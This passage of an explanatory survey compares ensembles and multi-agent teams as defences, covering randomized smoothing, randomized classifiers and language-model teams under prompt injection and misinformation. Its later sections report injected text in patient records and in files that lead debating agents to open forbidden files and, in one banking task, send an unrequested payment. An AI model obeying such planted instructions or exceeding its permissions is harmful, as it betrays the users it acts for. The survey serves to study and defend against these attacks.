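On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, Horváth and colleagues compared one network with an ensemble of ten that had the same design and training and differed only in their random seeds. With plain training on noisy images, the ensemble raised the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.648. Consistency training, which rewards a network for making similar predictions on noisy copies of the same image, gave a single network a radius of 0.708, higher than that of the ten plainly trained networks. An ensemble of ten networks with consistency training raised this only to 0.756.

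Unlike most tests of ensemble defences, these included comparisons between ensembles and single networks that used similar computing resources. With plain training, three ResNet-20 networks beat one ResNet-110, although they had 47% as many weights in total. With consistency training, five ResNet-20 networks were needed. Spending the same computation on more noisy copies for a single network helped much less, because extra copies only make the estimate of $p_A$ more precise, while averaging several networks raises $p_A$ itself.

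*Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also considers members trained by different methods and derives weights for combining them. With such mixtures, Horváth and colleagues increased the average radius by up to 5% over that of the best member.

### CEAR

CEAR, short for Certified Ensemble Adversarial Robustness (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026), is a more recent method meant to make an ensemble's members less alike. It first trains a teacher network on clean pictures, then uses the teacher's predictions to train the five student networks that form each ensemble. These predictions serve as "soft labels", such as 70% dog and 20% cat, which show which classes look similar. Each student has a different temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the soft labels spread their probability.

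The students learn these labels from noisy pictures. CEAR also varies the noise between 0.5 and 1.5 times a chosen level to try to give the students different weak points.

Sadig and colleagues tried two ways of combining the students' probabilities. The first is an average that gives more weight to students with higher certified accuracy on a separate set of pictures. The second is the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the students' own. One student with an extreme answer shifts the geometric median less than it would shift an average.

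The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and ResNet-110 networks throughout. The first four rows are from Horváth and colleagues and the rest are from Sadig and colleagues:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, plain noise training | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
| Ten networks, plain noise training | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
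| One network, consistency training | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 22.4 |
| Ten networks, consistency training | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 26.2 |
| One network, Sadig and colleagues' baseline | 64 | 38 | 15 | 5 |
| SWEEN | 68 | 44 | 20 | 8 |
| CEAR, weighted average | 68 | 44 | 23 | 10 |
| CEAR, geometric median | 63 | 39 | 17 | 8 |
| CEAR, geometric median, without varied noise | 70 | 44 | 25 | 11 |

CEAR's improvement over SWEEN is small here but larger at $\sigma = 1$, where the weighted average certifies 20% of pictures at radius 1, compared with 16% for SWEEN and 11% for one network. Varying the noise also helps more at that level, as the weighted average certifies only 15% without it.

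Sadig and colleagues call their baselines state of the art, but they date from 2019 and 2020. A single network with consistency training, a method from 2020, certifies 36% of pictures at radius 1, well above any version of CEAR. Horváth and colleagues tested on only 500 pictures, but this gap is larger than the resulting margin of error of about four points. The CEAR paper also contains at least one misprint, since it reports that the single network's certified accuracy on another dataset rises from 7% to 9% as the radius grows, which is impossible.

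Sadig and colleagues also attacked CEAR on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 60% against SWEEN. But they aimed each attack at one member and measured how well it transferred to the others, and an attack on the whole ensemble would probably succeed more often. CEAR's noise is partly meant to hide the gradient, which has protected other ensembles only until somebody found a way around it, but CEAR's certificate doesn't depend on the gradient being hidden.

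Five networks took 162 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, about five times as long as the 33 seconds one network took. These times can't include running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, because a single graphics card would have had to run it a billion times in 33 seconds. Certification with that many copies therefore probably takes far longer.

### What the certificate leaves out

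A radius of 0.64 doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, because that changes its three colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.73. It doesn't cover most rotations or stickers either. Horváth and colleagues warn that certificates like theirs do not yet extend to realistic changes, and that somebody could use them to persuade regulators that they do.

The choice of norm also matters a lot. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74. At radius 1.75, the best ensemble in Horváth and colleagues' tests had a certified accuracy of 25%. The leading networks on RobustBench classify about 71% of pictures correctly under the strongest known attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. That figure may fall if somebody finds a better attack, whereas the 25% is guaranteed and covers a larger set of changes. For pictures of 224 by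 224 pixels, a radius of 1 guarantees safety only if no number changes by more than about 0.7/255, which is less than one step of brightness.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound $p_A$ is about 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8 times $\sigma$, so nothing can be certified at radius 1 with $\sigma = 0.25$. In Sadig and colleagues' tests, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1 reduced a single network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76% to 64% and then 42%. CEAR's weighted-average ensemble lost less, falling from 76% to 68% and then 47%.

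Certifying one picture with ten networks takes about a million network runs. Horváth and colleagues found two ways to reduce this. If a user needs only a particular radius, the procedure can start with 100 copies of the picture and move up to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only while the result is unclear. It uses a stricter confidence level to allow for the repeated checks. The ensemble can also stop early when its first five members agree. Together, these methods made certification 12 to 67 times faster in most of their tests, and certifying the ensemble was sometimes faster than certifying one network with the standard procedure.

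### A guarantee from counting votes

A majority vote gives a simpler guarantee that holds for any norm. If no permitted change can make more than $m$ members wrong at once, an ensemble of $2m+1$ members always gives the right answer, because at least $m+1$ of them still vote for it. For example, three members are enough if no permitted change makes two of them wrong at once.

That condition is hard to prove. With five members, there are ten groups of three, and a proof has to show that no change within the budget fools all three members of any group. With nine members, there are 126 groups of five. Proving each member robust on its own would work, but a single member would then be enough. The vote helps on pictures where an attacker can fool each member separately but not a majority at once, and for those pictures the proof has to consider several networks together. *Certifying Joint Adversarial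 Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that earlier work on diverse ensembles had tested them only with existing attacks and certified none.

Low transfer between an ensemble's members does not prove that a single attack cannot fool several of them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) examined three networks trained with DVERGE, which gives members different non-robust features. Each network classified about 87% of pictures correctly when the attack targeted one of the others. But when the attack targeted all three together with a budget of 8/255, their average accuracy was only 14.9%. If no change could fool two of the three, that average would have been at least 66.7%.

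### Choosing a network at random

A randomised ensemble picks one of its networks at random for each picture and returns that network's answer. This takes no more computation per prediction than a single network. Researchers usually analyse this as a game in which the attacker knows every network and how often the ensemble uses it, but has to choose the altered picture before the ensemble picks a network. If an attack fools only one of two equally likely networks, it works half the time.

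Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues argued for this defence in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). They studied two-class problems in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering pictures. They proved that no fixed classifier and attack can each be the best reply to the other in this game, because once the classifier adapts to an attack, a different attack becomes better. They also proved that occasionally switching to a second classifier, the best reply to attacks on the first, lowers the worst-case error. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) later showed that the game always has approximate equilibria if both sides may randomise.

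A drawing by Pinot and colleagues shows the trade-off. An attacker can fool a classifier on eight points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which protects five of those points but exposes four others, so the attacker can now fool it on seven. With a random choice between two classifiers, two of the original eight attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time. On average, 6.5 attacks succeed.

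Pinot and colleagues built such a pair of networks by training one adversarially and the other on adversarial examples against the first. On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 0.031, a pair that used the second network 20% of the time classified 55% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the attack in this test was too weak. It followed the gradient of the two networks' average loss, which can point between the directions that would fool each network, so the attack may fool neither even when one would be easy to fool. Their own attack goes through the networks in turn, moves the input towards each one's nearest decision boundary and keeps a move if it doesn't raise the ensemble's average accuracy. On their version of the pair, accuracy was 61.1% under the old attack and 40.7% under theirs, below the 45.7%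 of the adversarially trained network alone. The same thing happened with five network designs and on four datasets, and the best policy was never to use the second network.

### When a random choice helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when random choice between two networks helps. Let $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ be the shares of pictures on which an attacker can fool networks A and B. Let $q$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but has no single change that fools both. Random choice beats both networks exactly when

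$$q > |\eta_A - \eta_B|$$

The best choice is then always an even split, with an error rate of $\frac{1}{2}(\eta_A + \eta_B - q)$. If the condition fails, the defender does at least as well by always using the better network. In these two invented examples, each with 100 pictures, A is equally robust but B is not:

| What the attacker can do | Similar networks | B has no robustness |
|---|---|---|
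| Fool either, but not both with one change | 20 | 20 |
| Fool both with one change | 26 | 30 |
| Fool only A | 4 | 0 |
| Fool only B | 10 | 50 |
| Fool neither | 40 | 0 |
| **Errors using A alone** | 50 | 50 |
| **Errors using B alone** | 56 | 100 |
| **Average errors with an even split** | 43 | 65 |

In the first example, $q$ is 20 and the difference between the networks is 6, so choosing at random helps. In the second, the difference is 50, and even using B only a tenth of the time raises the errors from 50 to 53. Pinot and colleagues' pair was like the second example, because the second network had almost no robustness of its own. Transfer makes the condition hard to meet even for similar networks, because it moves pictures from the first row to the second.

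Following this analysis, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained each new network on adversarial examples against the whole randomised ensemble. Under their stronger attack, five ResNet-20 networks scored 47.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.0% for one. Choosing at random among networks that were adversarially trained separately scored 45.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on training against the whole ensemble. The ensemble stores all five networks but runs only one at a time. In the same tests, they found that a larger adversarially trained network could match the leading averaged ensembles with the same amount of computation. This is evidence that the extra robustness of averaged ensembles, at least, comes from size.

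Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that, with only two classes, some fixed rule always does at least as well as a random one. In the first example above, suppose half the pictures are dogs and half are cats, with the same pattern of weaknesses in each class. The rule "answer dog unless both networks answer cat" gets a dog wrong only if one change fools both networks, which is possible for 26% of dogs. It gets a cat wrong if the attacker can fool either network, which is possible for 60% of cats. The average error rate is 43%, the same as with random choice, though the fixed rule has to run both networks.

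With more than two classes, a randomised classifier can resist attacks better than the best possible fixed one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five pictures from five classes, arranged in a ring. An attacker can change any two neighbours into the same picture, and no fixed label for that picture is right for both. A fixed classifier can therefore protect at most two of the five, so its error rate is at least 3/5. A classifier that picks randomly between the two possible labels is wrong half the time. The example needs more than two classes because neighbours must belong to different classes, and two classes cannot alternate around a ring of five.

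In other artificial examples, the advantage of randomness approaches 50 percentage points. Nobody has shown that real photographs share the structure of these examples to a useful extent.

These results all measure the average error on a single attempt. An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly needs only one favourable random draw. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%.

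## Groups of language models facing false or hostile input

Text has no equivalent of the perturbation budget for images, and one added sentence can reverse a model's answer. The sentence may be an instruction to the model, an attack known as prompt injection, or a false statement with no sign that it is false. Models in a team also read each other's messages, so one model's error can become part of another's input, which doesn't happen among the classifiers in an image ensemble.

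A group of language models faces two different threats: hostile input that every member reads, and a faulty member. Suppose somebody slips a note into a retailer's annual report, claiming that the company sells a warehouse every year as part of its ordinary business. If five models all read that report, the extra models help only if some of them reject the note. In the second case, the report is genuine, but one subagent misreads it or reports it falsely. Most of the subagents are still reliable, so the outcome depends on how much influence the faulty one has over the rest.

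### Early tests of debate as a defence

In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to pairs of models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3 families. Each pair debated for two rounds, and a classifier scored the answers from 0 (inoffensive) to 1 (offensive).

A Llama model with weakened safety training and a prompt that encouraged harmful answers scored 0.62 on a measure where lower is better. Revising its own answer twice lowered the score to 0.53, and debating a safety-trained model lowered it to 0.43. But the safety-trained model's score worsened from 0.28 to 0.36, so a developer would have done better to use that model alone. In a pair of older GPT models, one with a neutral prompt and one with a harmful prompt, the neutral model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67.

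The requests were fixed in advance, so these tests don't cover an attacker who knows about the debate. Chern and colleagues also didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

Papers on later team defences report better results, but there is still little information about side effects. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that makes 3.07 times as many model calls as a single model and takes 1.43 times as long. Its scores on general knowledge and school mathematics stay within about two points of the undefended model's, but those tests contain few harmless requests that look dangerous, so they are a weak check for wrongful refusals. Such refusals can increase substantially. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under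 Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), which tests a defence for single models, they rose from 9.6% to 19.6% with one model and from 8.0% to 25.6% with another.

### One false note in a patient's record

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) compare single models with teams when all of them read the same hostile text. They took 591 medical exam questions and added to each patient's record a passage that argued for a wrong answer. Some passages gave the model an instruction, while others imitated a clinical opinion. One team, MDAgents, gives each case to a single agent or a group, depending on how complex the case is. The other, MedAgents, has specialists discuss each case until they agree.

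The table shows how often the passage changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice, in per cent. PromptArmor, which looks for inserted text and removes it, was the strongest existing defence:

| System | No defence | PromptArmor | Sakib and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen model | 28.7 | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
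| Single Llama model | 52.2 | 17.7 | 5.6 |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9 | 23.9 | 7.4 |

MedAgents was somewhat harder to fool than the single model, but MDAgents was easier to fool when it ran on Llama. The hostile passage correlated the errors of agents in Llama teams. With it, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer, nearly always the one the attacker wanted, in almost two thirds of records, compared with about a fifth without an attack.

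False input can make each voter more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters then makes the majority less accurate. For example, if a false note lowers a model's chance of choosing the right one of two answers to 45%, a majority of 101 independent samples is right only about 16% of the time.

The defence in the last column relies on a curious weakness. When Sakib and colleagues asked a model separately whether the patient's findings supported the inserted text, it rejected the text in 84–89% of the cases where the system had followed it. Their defence therefore takes these steps after the system has answered:

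1. A small model sorts the record into findings, such as test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses or recommendations.
2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgments support the system's answer. If none do, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgment with the findings alone, without seeing the system's answer.
4. The software deletes unsupported judgments, and the system answers again.

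The separate check protects a single model about as well as a team, so the benefit comes from the check and not from using several models. It uses about 8,000 tokens per record, which costs $2 per thousand records, and lowers accuracy by less than half a point when there is no attack.

The defence sometimes deletes true information. When Sakib and colleagues added a true note to the records, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence. On a harder set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut this to 52% because the checking model lacked the medical knowledge to confirm the note. The defence also can't detect a falsified test result, since it treats findings as given.

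Most of these attacks were not designed to get around the defence. Attacks that targeted one of its steps succeeded 3–14% of the time, compared with 19–52% on the undefended systems. An attacker who could read the answer and rewrite the passage up to five times succeeded 27–35% of the time, compared with 54–84% without the defence. Each of these tests used only 100 cases, but they leave little doubt that repeated attempts help the attacker.

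### Voting among different judges

A vote might resist attacks better if it combines models from different families. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this on models that grade other models' answers, using hostile text meant to change the grade. The strongest attack fooled Gemma 3 4B 73.8% of the time. Majority votes by mixed committees of three, five and seven models reduced this to 39.4%, 26.8% and 19.3%. In preliminary tests, committees from a single family helped much less.

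Comparing the committee of three with Gemma overstates the committee's benefit, because Gemma was the most vulnerable judge. The same attack fooled Claude 3 Opus alone only 42.9% of the time, so the committee was hardly better than one well-chosen model.

The committee of seven did clearly better, but independence doesn't explain its result. Seven independent judges would have a failure rate of 19% if the attack fooled each about 35% of the time, but it fooled each of the five judges that Maloyan tested alone more often than that. Either the committee's members were more resistant than those five, or the attack suited one judge and transferred poorly to the others. If the second explanation is right, an attack aimed at the whole committee could succeed much more often, as adaptive attacks did against image ensembles.

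### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Voting protects a group's answer because most members have to be wrong for the group to be wrong. It doesn't prevent a harmful action in the same way, because once one agent has opened a forbidden file, the other agents' votes can't undo it.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with five debating agents on 56 office, travel and banking tasks. Hostile text was placed in a file or email that the agents had to read. When the text contained a request for a forbidden file, the single agent took an unauthorised action in 50% of tasks and the debating team in 96%. If five agents each independently had a 50% chance of taking such an action, at least one would do so 97% of the time. The debating agents weren't independent, but the calculation shows why a larger group can be less safe.

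Discussion can also turn a small lapse into a serious one. In one banking task, the user asked only for a change of address. The hostile text told the agents to open an old bill, which contained a request for a payment of 98.70. A single agent opened the bill and then changed the address without paying. In the team, two agents initially recommended paying and three didn't. After one round of debate all five favoured paying, and one that had previously rejected the payment called both tasks "essential updates". The orchestrator then sent the money.

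### One misinformed member

If one of three agents has a false belief and the other two are right, a vote without discussion gives the right answer, and discussion can only preserve or spoil that result. If two are wrong, the vote fails unless discussion corrects at least one of them. Whether discussion helps therefore depends largely on how many agents start out wrong.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with three open-weight models. They gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents and told none of them to deceive. In each case, they compared a debate with a vote among three separate answers, keeping the number of misinformed agents the same in both.

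With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote, and on moral judgment questions it was 7 to 12 points worse with all three models. With two or three misinformed agents, debate with GLM-4.7 or GPT-OSS beat the vote by up to 24 points, though Llama 3.3 benefited less consistently. When every agent had read the false passage, debate scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read it. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so these results are for particularly misleading passages.

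The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often, not because it was more persuasive. Agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's. Other agents adopted the false answer more often when the misinformed agent spoke last (24–62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

Other comparisons also need to match the number of misinformed members. On factual questions, Liu and colleagues found that fabricated documents changed 60% of a debating team's correct answers, about three quarters of the rate for a single agent. But only three of the five debaters had the documents in their databases, while the single agent had no clean database. Some of the apparent benefit of debate may come from the two clean databases.

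Majority voting overrules a lone dissenting model whether its answer is deceptive or correct. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that majority voting overruled a correct minority in about a quarter of disagreements. Always siding with the correct models would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

Debate also used far more tokens in Becker and colleagues' tests, at 10,000 to 50,000 per question compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote. The protection that added the fewest tokens was one sentence warning the agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning recovered up to 18 points in debates that ended in a vote, with no significant loss when the passage was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers.

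### Four scouts, one of them a liar

A model that receives several reports can make better decisions than it would by counting them if it learns which source to distrust. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with a listener model that makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. The listener cannot see the world, so it depends on reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout covers part of the truth, their reports overlap, and one scout lies at a fixed rate. The listener gets no warning that a scout might be unreliable.

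Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" permanently ignores a scout once its reports contradict those of two others. Suppose the first route allows a speed of 60 and the second 50. Two honest scouts report 60 for the first route, and the liar reports 20. The average is 47, so "trust everyone" takes the slower route. "Learn who lies" discards the 20, takes the faster route and ignores that scout from then on, even on routes where there are no other reports to check it against.

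The models' accuracy fell as the scout lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two routes. Newer models generally came closer to a policy with perfect knowledge of who was lying, and their ranking was the same in four scenarios.

This measures how well one listener judges its sources, so it is weak evidence about a team in which the scouts also talk to each other. The rule "learn who lies" also works only because the other scouts are honest. If two scouts repeated the same false source, a listener following the rule would reject the honest scout who contradicted them. Anthropic points out that simply making models more suspicious would do harm in other settings, such as the hidden-profile tasks, where the group has to believe a member who has facts that nobody else has.

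### Where a faulty member does the most damage

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six teams running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The teams wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated sentences and judged texts. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where the agents talk as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where one agent supervises others that also talk to each other.

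These averages may exaggerate the advantage of a hierarchy. Each structure had only two teams. One linear and one flat team only wrote code, the task that faulty agents damaged most, while both hierarchical teams did all four tasks. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to a supervisor that sees several versions of the same answer. If so, the team is protected by redundancy, which teams that divide up a task usually lack.

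A faulty agent near the top did more harm than one lower down. In one linear team, the coding score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, whose instructions the programmer follows. Liu and colleagues tested the extreme case by giving a debate's orchestrator hostile instructions, and every previously correct answer became wrong.

With an honest orchestrator, the debates held up surprisingly well even when most of the agents lied. Three of the five agents gave the same wrong answer, which would have won a majority vote. The orchestrator also read the agents' evidence, and it was misled on 15 of 53 questions (28%) with GPT-4o and 2 of 61 with GPT-6 Astra. When the three liars gave unrelated wrong answers, the GPT-4o team failed on 11% of questions. In each of these tests, at most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer changed their answers.

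*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system meant to avoid depending on one orchestrator. Several evaluators score every answer, and a rule designed to withstand a few evaluators giving false scores combines the results. The system reached 71% accuracy. Systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it reached 64% when two thirds had to agree and 50% when a simple majority was enough.

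Huang and colleagues restored much of the lost performance without changing which agents reported to which. They told every agent to challenge work that looked wrong, and added an inspector that read and corrected each message before it reached the next agent. In a linear coding team, a faulty programmer had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The inspector alone raised it to 74.4, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0. Unlike the checker in Becker and colleagues' debates, the inspector caught errors before other agents had built on them. Mistakes in code are also probably easier to identify than a false but plausible fact.
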